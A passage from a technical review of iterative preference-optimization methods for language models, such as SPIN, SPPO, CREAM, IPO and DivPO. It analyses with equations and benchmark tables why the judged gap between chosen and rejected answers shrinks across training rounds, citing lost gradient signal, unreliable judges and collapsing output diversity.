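Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers. The proof treats the gradient as a smooth function of the representation and applies the mean value theorem. The constant $C$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes along the straight line from $h_w$ to $h_l$. If the representations converge and $C$ stays below a fixed limit, the direction term must go to zero.

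The theorem shows that $C$ is finite for each pair, but gives no limit that holds for all pairs. Suppose two solutions to an arithmetic problem match word for word until the last token, which is 12 in one and 13 in the other. The model computes the probability of that token from a vector $h$, which is the same for both solutions because everything before the token is the same. In the matrix that turns $h$ into token scores, the difference between the two gradients is exactly

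$$(e_{12} - e_{13})\,h^{\top},$$

where $e_{12}$ has a one in the position for the token 12 and zeros elsewhere. Its size is $\sqrt{2}\,\|h\|$, however long the shared text is. Averaged over 400 tokens, the representations of the two solutions would be almost identical, yet the gradient would be as large as ever and would concern the one token that matters. The constant for this pair has to be very large.

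The proof also assumes a smooth one-to-one map between answers and vectors. Text is discrete, so most points on the line between two answers' vectors don't correspond to any answer. The result gives a reason to expect smaller gradients from paraphrases, but it does not prove that every close pair produces them.

Even if the gradient does shrink, the updates may not. Language-model training usually relies on an adaptive optimizer such as AdamW or RMSProp, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Halve every gradient and, once the estimate has adjusted, the updates are as large as before. (This rescaling applies to whole batches, so in a mixed batch a close pair still has less influence than a distant one.)

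What the optimizer can't restore is the ratio of signal to noise. For a single parameter, let $\rho$ be the average gradient divided by the standard deviation of the batch-to-batch noise, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. Ignoring the learning-rate schedule, $n$ steps move the parameter in the useful direction by about

$$\frac{n\,\eta\,\rho}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}},$$

while the noise moves it at random by about $\sqrt{n}\,\eta/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$. A round of 5,000 pairs with 32 pairs to a batch has 156 steps.

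| Signal-to-noise ratio $\rho$ | Useful movement | Random movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 $\eta$ | 9 $\eta$ |
| 0.1 | 16 $\eta$ | 12 $\eta$ |
| 0.01 | 1.6 $\eta$ | 12 $\eta$ |

In the last row, the parameter moves about as far as it would by chance, while training appears to continue at a normal pace. A lost signal therefore tends to show up as drift, and the signal can be lost even when the logged gradient norm looks normal. Unreliable labels lower the ratio because wrong labels cancel right ones in the average gradient without removing any noise.

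### When SPIN's two answers coincide

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) has no judge, but *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) report that it also runs out of signal, and they give the same explanation. If the model's answer becomes identical to the dataset's, the implicit margin is zero for every policy, so SPIN's loss is constant. Every policy then minimizes the loss, and nothing keeps the policy from drifting during training.

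Their remedies differ. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* introduces T-SPIN, which adds a third answer $y_0$ written by the initial model. With $y$ for the dataset's answer, $y'$ for the current model's and $\ell$ for the logistic loss, T-SPIN minimizes the average of

$$\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi(y) - \alpha\log\pi(y')\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi(y') - \alpha\log\pi(y_0)\big).$$

The first term of T-SPIN's loss compares the dataset with the current model, and the second compares the current model with its starting point. When the first term no longer provides a training signal, the second still produces a gradient. T-SPIN also drops the reference model, so the loss acts on the same log-probabilities that the model uses to generate text.

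SPACE treats the task as classification. Write $r$ for the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of the round. With equal numbers of dataset and model answers, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-r(y')\big).$$

If $y$ and $y'$ are the same text, this is lowest at $r = 0$, where it equals 1.39, and rises to 1.63 at $r = 1$ or $r = -1$. Identical answers therefore discourage the policy from changing, whereas under SPIN they have no effect.

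Both groups trained for five rounds with 50,000 UltraChat answers and averaged the scores on ten benchmarks.

| Round | SPIN, Zephyr-7B | T-SPIN, Zephyr-7B | SPIN, Mistral-7B | SPACE, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 38.56 | 38.56 | 48.42 | 48.42 |
| 1 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 48.51 | 50.18 |
| 2 | 39.84 | 42.56 | 47.82 | 51.48 |
| 3 | 41.14 | 42.79 | 49.33 | 51.83 |
| 4 | 40.92 | 43.23 | 48.61 | 52.03 |
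| 5 | 40.62 | 43.47 | 48.57 | 52.43 |

SPIN peaks in the third round in both experiments and then declines, while the modified methods keep rising. But the declines are small and uneven. On Zephyr, SPIN lost about four points on MMLU between the third and fifth rounds but gained more than eight on IFEval, a test of following instructions. On Mistral, most of the decline comes from GSM8K, where SPIN scored 38.3, 32.9, 40.3, 34.9 and 34.7 over the five rounds. The peak in the third round may be due to chance.

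The larger problem with this explanation is that a lost signal can't make a model worse by itself. If two answers are identical, the loss is constant and their gradients cancel exactly, so the pair doesn't change the policy.

Identical distributions are a different matter from identical answers. In the earlier example where data and policy both give two possible answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the texts still differ in 32% of pairs, and the loss is not constant. If the policy's log-odds shift by $\delta$, half of those pairs get a margin of $\lambda\delta$ and half get $-\lambda\delta$, and the average loss rises by

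$$0.32\left[\frac{\ell(\lambda\delta) + \ell(-\lambda\delta)}{2} - \log 2\right].$$

This is positive for any shift, so the loss pulls the policy back to the data.

The argument is partly right when the pull is very weak, as it can be. A shift of one in the log-odds would take the first answer from 80% to 92%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, SPIN's usual setting, this shift raises the loss by only 0.0004. When the loss is this flat, chance imbalances in the sample can easily outweigh the pull, and an adaptive optimizer (RMSProp, in the SPACE experiments) turns their small gradients into full-sized steps. With $\lambda = 5$, the same shift raises the loss by 0.58, more than a thousand times as much. Chen and colleagues' switch to $\lambda = 5$ and a lower learning rate may be why their original SPIN run levelled off instead of declining.

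SPACE's signal also vanishes at the target, because its gradient for each answer contains the factor $p_{\text{data}} - p_t$, the difference between the probabilities that the dataset and the current model assign to that answer. A method should stop once it has reached its target. SPACE's advantage is a stronger pull back towards the target when noise disturbs the policy.

SPIN's answers were also probably still distinguishable from the dataset's when its scores fell. In the second round on Zephyr, Wang, Sun and colleagues found that the dataset's answers still had a clearly higher implicit reward than the model's own, but their log-probabilities remained lower, so the policy was unlikely to generate them. In the first round on Mistral, Wang, Chen and colleagues found likelihood displacement. The dataset's answers became less likely under SPIN, but the margin grew because the model's own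 answers became less likely faster. Under SPACE, the dataset's answers became more likely. If likelihood displacement recurs in every round of SPIN, it could degrade the model without the gap closing.

An ablation in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* suggests that SPIN's decline may have more to do with its reference model than with a lost gap. The ablation removes T-SPIN's comparison with the initial model's answers, leaving only the signal from the gap between the dataset and the current model. If losing that signal caused SPIN's decline, this version's average score should also peak and fall. Instead it went from 39.75 to 39.45, 41.63, 41.64 and 41.79. Like full T-SPIN, this version has no reference model. Full T-SPIN finished 1.7 points higher, so comparing with the initial answers did help. But because no judge is involved, that comparison rewards the model for moving away from its initial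 answers whether or not the newer ones are better.

### Confident judgments between answers that mean the same

A good judge should give two answers of the same meaning and quality about equal chances of winning. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *S-SPPO* that PairRM, a small reward model that compares answers in pairs, often doesn't. It could give one answer a probability of winning close to 1 even when the two had an embedding similarity above 0.9.

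This has been studied in SPPO, an iterative method in which the judge's confidence enters the loss. For each answer, the judge estimates the probability $P$ that it beats a typical answer from the current policy. Training moves the change in the answer's log-probability towards $(P - \tfrac12)/\beta$. An unjustified estimate of 0.95 therefore produces a large update, even though the answers may differ only in wording. DPO avoids this problem by ignoring the judge's confidence, but it then gives an unjustified label as much weight as a well-founded one.

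Their method, S-SPPO, pulls the judge's estimate towards one half as the similarity $S$ of the two answers rises:

$$P_c = \tfrac12 + (1 - S)\big(P - \tfrac12\big).$$

With $P = 0.95$ and $S = 0.9$, the corrected estimate is 0.545, and the target for the log-probability change is a tenth of its uncorrected value. A second term in the loss pushes the policy's internal representations of the two answers apart.

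SPPO's overconfident labels are well documented, but they did little damage. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, plain SPPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.8% after three rounds. Correcting the estimates raised this to 46.2%, pushing the representations apart raised it to 45.2%, and doing both raised it to 47.5%. Plain SPPO's Arena-Hard scores over the three rounds were 31.0, 30.1 and 29.8. The paper calls this a severe collapse, but the fall is 1.2 points, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* gives margins of error of about two points for models at this level. Over the same rounds, SPPO's win rate on AlpacaEval rose by nine points, and on Mistral-7B its Arena-Hard score rose too.

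Similarity in meaning also does not reliably show whether a label can be trusted. The solutions ending in 12 and 13 would have nearly the same embedding, so S-SPPO would suppress the pair's training signal even if the judge had checked the arithmetic. The correction suits chat, where similar answers tend to be equally good, better than mathematics or code, where similar pairs with reliable labels make the best hard negatives. The term that separates representations moves the two answers apart inside the network without improving either one, so we can no longer learn much about the pairs from representation distance.

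### Judges that contradict themselves from round to round

A noisy judge may prefer one of two equally good answers in one round and the other in the next. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) used this inconsistency to detect unreliable labels without an outside judge. In each round, it ranked the same five answers with both the current model and the previous round's model, then compared the rankings.

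They worked with models of about seven billion parameters, which grade poorly when prompted to act as a judge, so they used the policy's own implicit reward, $\log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_0$ is the initial model. The chosen answer is then the one whose probability has risen the most since training began. A mistake in one round raises the probability of bad answers, which makes similar answers more likely to be chosen in the next round.

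For ordinary self-rewarding on Llama-3, the two models put a given pair of answers in the same order only 39% of the time after the first preference round and 46% after the second, compared with 50% expected by chance. They picked the same best and worst answers for 3% of prompts at first and 12% later. With five answers, chance would give 5%.

The exact level of agreement is open to question because the study's two rank correlations are inconsistent. For ordinary self-rewarding after the first round, the study reports an average Kendall correlation of −0.22 and an average Spearman correlation of 0.36. For rankings of five answers without ties, an average Spearman correlation of 0.36 implies an average Kendall correlation of at least 0.09, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. By every measure, though, the labels were much less stable than under CREAM, the paper's modified method.

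CREAM averages the agreement over all prompts into one number $c$ and trains on a mixture of the pairs as labeled, with weight $c$, and the same pairs with the labels swapped, with weight $1 - c$. With a fixed $c$, the loss for a pair is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, which is about 1.0 for $c = 0.73$, whereas the plain DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Because $c$ is the same for every pair, CREAM makes training more conservative across the whole round and doesn't single out the doubtful pairs.

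Agreement rose to 73% and then 92% under CREAM. Part of that rise is automatic, since a model that changes less in a round will agree more with its predecessor. Average accuracy on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning is better evidence.

| | Llama-3, round 1 | Llama-3, round 2 | Llama-2, round 1 | Llama-2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 80.99 | 80.71 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
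| CREAM | 81.72 | 83.37 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| Outside judge | 83.09 | 82.12 | 58.86 | 59.35 |

Llama-2 started with a score of 49.35. It lost nine points when trained on its own labels and gained ten when trained on labels from an outside reward model, which also had access to the tasks' correct answers. Both runs used the same model, prompts and sampling. This is the clearest case of a lost signal in any of these studies, because the policy could still improve a great deal but training on its own labels made it worse.

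CREAM prevented the collapse but recovered little of the available gain. A simpler penalty on large changes, which uses no information about agreement, also prevented most of the damage and finished at 48.08. Such caution limits the harm from bad labels but doesn't supply the missing information. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because successive models can share a bias and consistently agree on the wrong answer.

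### When the policy outgrows its judge

A judge with a constant error rate on old answers can still fail on new ones, because later answers are closer together and harder to rank. This concern motivates *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, which predicts that progress from self-rewarding will soon level off because the method trains the model to write better answers but doesn't directly train it to grade them. The paper's meta-rewarding loop therefore trains the grading as well.

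At first sight, the comparison with ordinary self-rewarding, using the same safeguard against long answers, fits the prediction. Length-controlled win rates over four rounds were 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5% for ordinary self-rewarding, which doesn't train the judge, and 27.9%, 32.7%, 35.5% and 39.4% for meta-rewarding, which does. In the fourth round, ordinary self-rewarding gained only 0.6 points, while meta-rewarding gained 3.9.

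But the meta-rewarding loop trained its judge only in the first two rounds. The third and fourth used only answer pairs, so the biggest difference appeared two rounds after judge training ended. The two loops also used different settings for the length safeguard in the last round, which may explain part of the difference.

Direct tests of the judges gave mixed results (all figures exclude ties). In the first test, each judge picked the best and worst of seven answers from the original model, and GPT-4 then compared the two. GPT-4 agreed with the untrained judge's choice 60% of the time after the first round and 78% after the fourth, while its agreement with the trained judge rose from 69% to 79%. Ordinary self-rewarding seems to have improved the untrained judge as a side effect, leaving the two about level by the end. In the second test, which used pairs chosen by GPT-4, the untrained judge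 was right only 53% of the time after the fourth round and the trained judge 60%. However, this test had at most 170 pairs, so the standard error is about four points.

All of these tests used answers from the original model. They are useful for checking whether the judge improved on a fixed task, but a judge that is right 78% of the time on those answers could do much worse on the fourth model's more uniform ones. A strong outside judge may not solve this either. When Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, chose the pairs, the win rate after one round was 24.6%, below the 27.9% reached when the model graded its own answers. The paper suggests that the reward model favored long answers.

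### Accurate judges that give nearly equal scores

Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reinforcement learning by policy gradient, which raises the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its score. They prove that if a reward model gives the initial policy's answers nearly equal scores, both the reward and the true quality of the answers improve slowly, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

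The reason is visible in the gradient for a single prompt. Leaving out the penalty for drift, it is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most the standard deviation of the scores times the typical size of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$. A judge that scores three answers 4.00, 4.01 and 4.02 ranks them as well as one that scores them 2, 3 and 4, but it produces a gradient a hundred times smaller.

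This standard deviation is the within-prompt spread, and the best-versus-worst gap is proportional to it. For policy gradient, a shrinking judged gap therefore means a flatter objective. Razin and colleagues also show that the spread depends on the policy as much as on the reward model. The same judge, unchanged, may therefore separate the first round's answers well but barely separate the fourth's.

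The theorem doesn't apply to DPO, which discards the scores once it has the labels. A small spread still weakens DPO when the judge is noisy, because more of the labels are wrong. Rescaling the scores would therefore speed up policy gradient but have no effect on DPO. Averaging several judgments or switching to a more accurate judge could help both.

### Complaints from real users

The rejected answers can also come from outside the loop. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes them from real ChatGPT conversations in which the user expressed dissatisfaction, for instance by correcting the assistant or asking it to try again. In a collection of about 89,000 conversations, GPT-4 labeled about 12% as dissatisfied and only 5% as satisfied. In each round, the current policy writes a new answer from a prompt that includes the complaint and an instruction to improve. This becomes the chosen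 answer, and the one the user complained about remains the rejected answer.

In a five-round run on Qwen2.5-7B, the score on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, rose from 48.7 to a peak of 52.5 in the fourth round, then fell to 51.2 in the fifth. SPIN and an iterative form of DPO both peaked in the first round. The comparison with iterative DPO is limited evidence because no judge chose between its two answers. The policy wrote one answer with the complaint in its context and one without, and the first was automatically labeled as better.

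DRIFT makes a similar but safer assumption, since a user has objected to the rejected answer. Wang, Li and colleagues also prove that DRIFT's gradient stays above a fixed minimum. The proof assumes that a fixed share of pairs always keeps a substantial weight and a substantial difference between the two answers' gradients, which is most of its conclusion. Nothing guarantees this in practice. The users complained about another model's mistakes, and once the policy has learned to avoid them, the same pairs will have a wide gap and provide little training signal.

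## The case that a smaller gap means lost diversity

The gap also closes if the policy's answers to the same prompt become nearly identical, because the chosen and rejected samples in later rounds then barely differ.

The training loop can reduce diversity by itself. Suppose a model rhymes half the time when asked for a poem about the sea, and the judge slightly prefers rhyme. Training makes rhyme more probable, so more of the next round's samples rhyme and fewer pairs contrast the two forms. The judge favors rhyme again in the pairs that do. After enough rounds, almost every sample rhymes. The gap has shrunk, but the model hasn't become better at writing either kind of poem.

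### A slight preference, repeated

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyzes this loop for Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO whose best policy has a simple formula. Write $P_{ij}$ for the probability that the judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$, and $\mu_t$ for the distribution that supplies the answers in round $t$. The policy after the round is

$$\pi_{t+1}(i) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)}(i)\,\exp\Big(\beta \sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_t(j)\Big).$$

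The sum is answer $i$'s average win rate against the sampled answers. In this formula, $\beta$ is the inverse of the penalty for drift, so a large $\beta$ produces a large update, the opposite of its effect in DPO.

Two settings control the feedback:

$$\mu_t = \lambda\,\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_0, \qquad \pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}.$$

A fraction $\lambda$ of the samples comes from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed distribution $\pi_0$. A second setting, $\alpha$, controls how closely the reference model follows the policy. At $\alpha = 0$ the reference never changes, and at $\alpha = 1$ the current policy replaces it every round.

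Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the judge prefers A in 60% of comparisons. A's average win rate is $0.5\mu_A + 0.6\mu_B$ and B's is $0.4\mu_A + 0.5\mu_B$. The difference is 0.1 whatever the mixture of samples, so with $\beta = 5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the log-odds of A over B rise by 0.5 every round.

| Rounds completed | Probability of A | Sampled pairs with two different answers |
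|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 39% |
| 4 | 88% | 21% |
| 6 | 95% | 9% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 1.3% |

The judge's preference stayed the same throughout. It would still pick B in 40% of direct comparisons, but the policy now writes B less than 1% of the time. The final policy wins about 55% of comparisons with the original, so training raised the win rate by only five points while removing nearly all the variety on this prompt.

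If A and B have fixed scores, the average score difference between two random samples falls nearly fortyfold, in proportion to the last column. Drawing more samples delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. Seven samples include both answers 98% of the time at the start and less than 5% of the time after ten rounds.

DPO shifts toward A faster under the same 60/40 preference. Its best policy raises the log-odds of A by $\beta\log(0.6/0.4)$ per round, which is about 2.0 for $\beta = 5$, so A passes 98% after two rounds. Real loops move more slowly because they stop far short of the best policy each round. They also train on a limited number of pairs. Once only 1% of those pairs contain both answers, a batch has almost no information about A versus B, so the loop would probably slow down as variety runs out.

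### The moving reference model

With a partly fixed reference, A's log-odds $z$ follow

$$z_{t+1} = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)z_{\text{ref}} + 0.5.$$

If the fixed reference gives both answers 50%, A's log-odds settle at $0.5/(1-\alpha)$. A's probability then ends at 62% for $\alpha = 0$, 73% for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 99.3% for $\alpha = 0.9$. With a fixed reference ($\alpha = 0$), nothing changes after the first round, but with full replacement ($\alpha = 1$), the penalty for drift restarts each round, so every round adds another 0.5 to the log-odds and A's probability approaches 100%.

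The general theorem requires strongly transitive preferences, which means that the answers can be ranked and the preference between any two is at least as strong as the preference between any pair within that range. Under a mild strictness condition, fully replacing the reference then moves all the probability to the top answer. Partially replacing it leaves the other answers some probability, but their share in the limiting policy approaches zero as $\beta\lambda/(1-\alpha)$ grows.

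This ratio suggests that sampling more from the current policy also speeds up the collapse, though the evidence for that is weaker. In the two-answer case, $\lambda$ has no effect. In the theorem's bound, $\lambda$ multiplies a constant that contains the factor $1-\lambda$, so the bound guarantees nothing when all samples come from the current policy.

With three answers, the effect can go either way. Suppose A and B are good, C is bad, and the judge prefers A to B 60% of the time. If A beats C 99% of the time and B beats C 98% of the time, comparisons with C give A an advantage of one percentage point over B, while comparisons among good answers give it ten. A policy that mostly writes good answers then separates A from B faster. But if the judge prefers A to B 55% of the time, A beats C 90% of the time, and B beats C 70% of the time, comparisons with C give A a 20-point advantage, while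 comparisons among good answers give it five. For DPO, the best policy doesn't depend on the sampling distribution when the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model.

Sampling from the policy makes the less favored answers scarce in the training data, while replacing the reference model allows a slight preference to build up round after round. The usual explanation, that a model narrows because it trains on its own samples, leaves out the effect of replacing the reference.

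### Preferences that go in a circle

Preferences don't always fall into one order. A judge might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for brevity. Suppose each of these preferences has a probability of $\tfrac12 + a$. An even mixture of the three answers is then a resting point of the IPO loop, but the policy moves away from it after any small disturbance if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\beta^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1.$$

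With 60/40 preferences, $\beta = 5$ and all samples from the current policy, this happens once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.96. For DPO the second term is sixteen times as large, so the same settings are unstable even with a fixed reference.

In this case the sampling matters, because the best answer depends on what the policy currently writes. When it mostly writes A, C wins the most comparisons. When it mostly writes C, B wins the most, and when it mostly writes B, A does. The sampled answers may become more alike as the policy comes to favor one of the three and more varied as it shifts to the next, so a few rounds of shrinking gaps could be part of a cycle.

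The IPO loop is certain to settle on a single mixture, from any starting point, if

$$\alpha + \frac{\beta\lambda}{2}\,\big\|P - \tfrac12\big\|_2 < 1,$$

where the norm measures how far the preferences are from indifference. In the two-answer example with $\lambda = 1$, the condition is $\alpha < 0.75$. It is cautious, since that example settles for any $\alpha$ below 1. It also doesn't guarantee much variety. At $\alpha = 0.74$, the policy settles with A at 87%.

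*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* tests these results in simulations based on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers on five attributes. Each simulation takes four answers to one prompt and, for every pair, picks an attribute at random and converts the difference in ratings into a preference probability. This produced 4,924 strongly transitive sets of preferences and 118 with cycles. Over 3,000 rounds of the IPO update, raising $\alpha$ or $\beta\lambda$ brought the policy close to a single answer in the transitive sets and made the policy swing more widely in the cyclic ones. Raising $\lambda$ alone left slightly more variety in the transitive sets, under both IPO and DPO.

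These simulations apply the formula to plausible preferences and don't use a language model. Some of the preferences are odd because the attributes include complexity and verbosity, so an answer can win by being wordier.

### When the judge has no favorite

An answer checker gives every correct solution the same score, so no slight preference among them can accumulate. In the formula above, two solutions with $P_{ij} = \tfrac12$ and equal win rates against the other answers keep their relative probabilities. Training methods that learn from samples may still favor one over the other.

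Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, derive how three methods redistribute probability among correct solutions. STaR fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions. If $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the probabilities of two of them and $p_C$ is the total probability of all correct solutions, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \frac{p_a - p_b}{p_C}.$$

The more common solution appears more often in the training data, which makes it more common still, until it is the only one left. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each sample relative to others for the same problem, reinforces all correct solutions equally. Their relative probabilities stay the same on average, but chance differences between batches make them drift, and nothing corrects the drift. Under DPO, according to the same analysis, rarer correct solutions become more likely relative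 to common ones until all are equally likely.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar simulated training with twelve possible solutions, eight of them correct. STaR converged on a single solution almost immediately. GRPO took about 4,700 steps to do so in the median run with 16 samples per step, and with 64 samples it hadn't converged after 5,000. DPO spread probability across the correct solutions.

The simulation isn't strong evidence that a checker would protect real DPO loops from losing good solutions. In its main version, each correct solution's training signal is minus the logarithm of its frequency among the samples, which already favors rare solutions. A version closer to ordinary DPO compares pairs but allows ties. A tie moves two equally good solutions towards the same probability. The loops in the earlier sections discard ties, so they lack this effect.

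A short calculation suggests the opposite, at least for the start of a round. If the policy is a table with one adjustable score per solution, and each pair contains a correct and an incorrect sample, then every pair starts with a weight of one half, and a DPO step raises the chosen solution's score and lowers the rejected one's. Solution $a$ is chosen in a fraction $p_a/p_C$ of pairs, so the log-ratio of $a$ to $b$ changes in proportion to $(p_a - p_b)/p_C$, as under STaR. Later in the round, the weights on common solutions shrink and rarer ones can catch up. Which effect is larger probably depends on how long the round lasts and how often the loop replaces the samples.

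In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) come close to testing this. They repeatedly asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent a person's first name, city of birth and occupation, in a fixed format. The reward was 1 for the right format and 0 otherwise, so it favored no name over another. They measured variety as the number of distinct values divided by the number of correctly formatted answers, averaged over the three attributes.

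DPO on pairs from the original model gave 20.4%, while online DPO, which draws new samples from the current policy at every step, gave 8.5%. Almost all of the roughly 10,000 answers were in the right format in both cases, so formatting errors don't explain the difference. The model lost more diversity when the pairs came from its own changing output, even though the reward did not favor any name over another.

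The untrained model's 24.1% is harder to compare because only 46% of its answers had the right format, and a smaller collection tends to have a larger share of distinct values. The untrained model produced about 1,390 distinct names, DPO about 2,280 and online DPO about 1,160. So it isn't clear that ordinary DPO lost any variety of names, but online DPO clearly did.

### How much variety is left before the first round

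A model may also lose its variety before the loop begins. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the Olmo 3 models, for which the developers released a checkpoint after every stage of training. All the models have seven billion parameters and start from the same base model. For each of 15 tasks, Karouzos and his co-authors sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured how far apart the answers' sentence embeddings were. (An embedding represents a text as a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors.)

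The Think models were first trained with supervised fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions from two teacher models. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on answers from a wider range of sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Changes in variety are in percentage points, with the base model's variety set at 100%.

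| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93% |

DPO seems to damage variety in the Instruct models but hardly at all in the Think models, most likely because fine-tuning had already removed most of the Think models' variety. An engineer who sees little change in variety over several rounds should also check how much there was at the start. A loop that begins with a narrow model can have a small gap in its first round, so later rounds may not have caused it.

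These models went through only one DPO stage, so the figures don't show how fast repeated rounds would reduce variety. They do suggest that outside data can restore some lost variety. The Instruct models started from the narrowed Think model, and their broader fine-tuning data restored a median of 40% of the variety that model had lost.

The loss of diversity was mostly in meaning. On a story-writing task, the final Think model told more similar stories than the base model, though in more varied language. The average distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Whether a training loop appears to lose variety can therefore depend on the metric.

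### Choosing pairs that keep variety

If training on the most common good answers narrows the range of the model's answers, training on rare good answers should help. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps the DPO loss and changes only how the training loop forms preference pairs.

1. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers near the top of the score range form one group, and answers near the bottom form another. A parameter $\rho$ sets the width of each group as a share of the range.
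3. The most unusual answer in the top group becomes the chosen one.
4. The most typical answer in the bottom group becomes the rejected one.

An "unusual" response can be one that is improbable under the model, uses rare words, or is different according to another language model. When inventing people, online DivPO with the word-frequency measure produced 54.1% distinct values, compared with 8.5% for online DPO, and 99.8% of DivPO's answers had the right format.

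Stories are a harder test, because the answers differ in quality. Lanchantin and colleagues trained models to list five keywords for a story with a given title, using pairs drawn from 100 samples per title. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 distinct words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. The DivPO model's 16 lists contained 58 distinct words and had the same average reward. Across the test set, DivPO with $\rho = 30\%$ produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its reward was 6.4% lower.

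They then had the untrained Llama model expand each list into a one-paragraph story, 16 stories per title.

| Source of the keywords | Distinct words in the stories | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 10\%$ | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 20\%$ | 784 | 0.1603 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 30\%$ | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 50\%$ | 921 | 0.1528 |

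Greater variety came with lower scores here. At $\rho = 10\%$, the stories kept more variety than with DPO and still scored higher than the untrained model's. At 20% and above, they were more varied than the untrained model's but scored slightly lower. The count of distinct words also measures only wording, which can become more varied while meaning narrows, although different keywords probably do lead to different stories.

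DivPO makes the gap harder to interpret. Its two groups, like the score bands in the meta-rewarding loop, allow pairs with closer scores, so a loop that switched to DivPO would show a smaller gap while its answers became more varied.

In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) tested a remedy for lost diversity. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on GSM8K or on MATH, a set of harder problems, and then ran six rounds of training in which an answer checker sorted the model's solutions into right and wrong ones. Without the remedy, both the right and the wrong solutions became less varied from round to round. Logging the judged gap would not have revealed this decline, because the checker only marks solutions right or wrong, so the gap between them can't shrink.

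Measured variety fell most on easy problems. On problems the model solved at least 80% of the time, it fell by 44% among right solutions and 53% among wrong ones, compared with 20% and 25% on the hardest problems. The plain loop also lost more variety with 50 samples per problem than with 10. With 50, the loop may have found a rare wrong solution to many easy problems it would otherwise have skipped, and so trained more on easy problems.

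This result seems to contradict the prediction that DPO evens out the probabilities of correct solutions. But half of the loss in Qin and colleagues' loop is a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen solution. This amounts to fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions, as STaR does, so the term may have caused some of the narrowing.

DIVE makes two changes. It keeps the solutions from all earlier rounds as candidates for new pairs, and it selects among them to increase variety. It first removes solutions whose embeddings are extreme outliers, because these are often poor. It then starts from a random solution and repeatedly adds the remaining one that most increases the variety of the selected set. The table compares the best round of each loop, with 50 samples per problem.

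| | GSM8K, plain | GSM8K, DIVE | MATH, plain | MATH, DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording, right solutions | 0.309 | 0.448 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Variety of meaning, right solutions | 0.106 | 0.152 | 0.228 | 0.273 |
| Accuracy with one sample | 71.8% | 72.2% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| At least one of 50 samples right | 97.5% | 97.2% | 60.6% | 58.6% |

DIVE kept much more variety without losing accuracy. But the model didn't solve more problems in 50 attempts, and on MATH it solved slightly fewer, so some of the variety may be in how the solutions are written rather than in methods that work on different problems.

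Keeping old solutions worked better than sampling more new ones. In one comparison on GSM8K, the candidate pool grew from 10 to 60 per problem over six rounds, either by keeping earlier solutions or by drawing more from the current model. Keeping earlier solutions preserved more variety and took 60 samples per problem in total, compared with 210 for drawing new ones. The two-answer example predicts this. Once an answer's probability has fallen to 0.7%, 60 new samples miss it about two thirds of the time, but a copy stored in an early round is still available.

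### Fewer errors or fewer kinds of good answer

Training is partly meant to remove answers. A model that stops making arithmetic mistakes writes fewer different solutions, which is an improvement. Removing redundant answers may also be harmless, since someone who asks for the sum of two numbers needs only one method of adding them.

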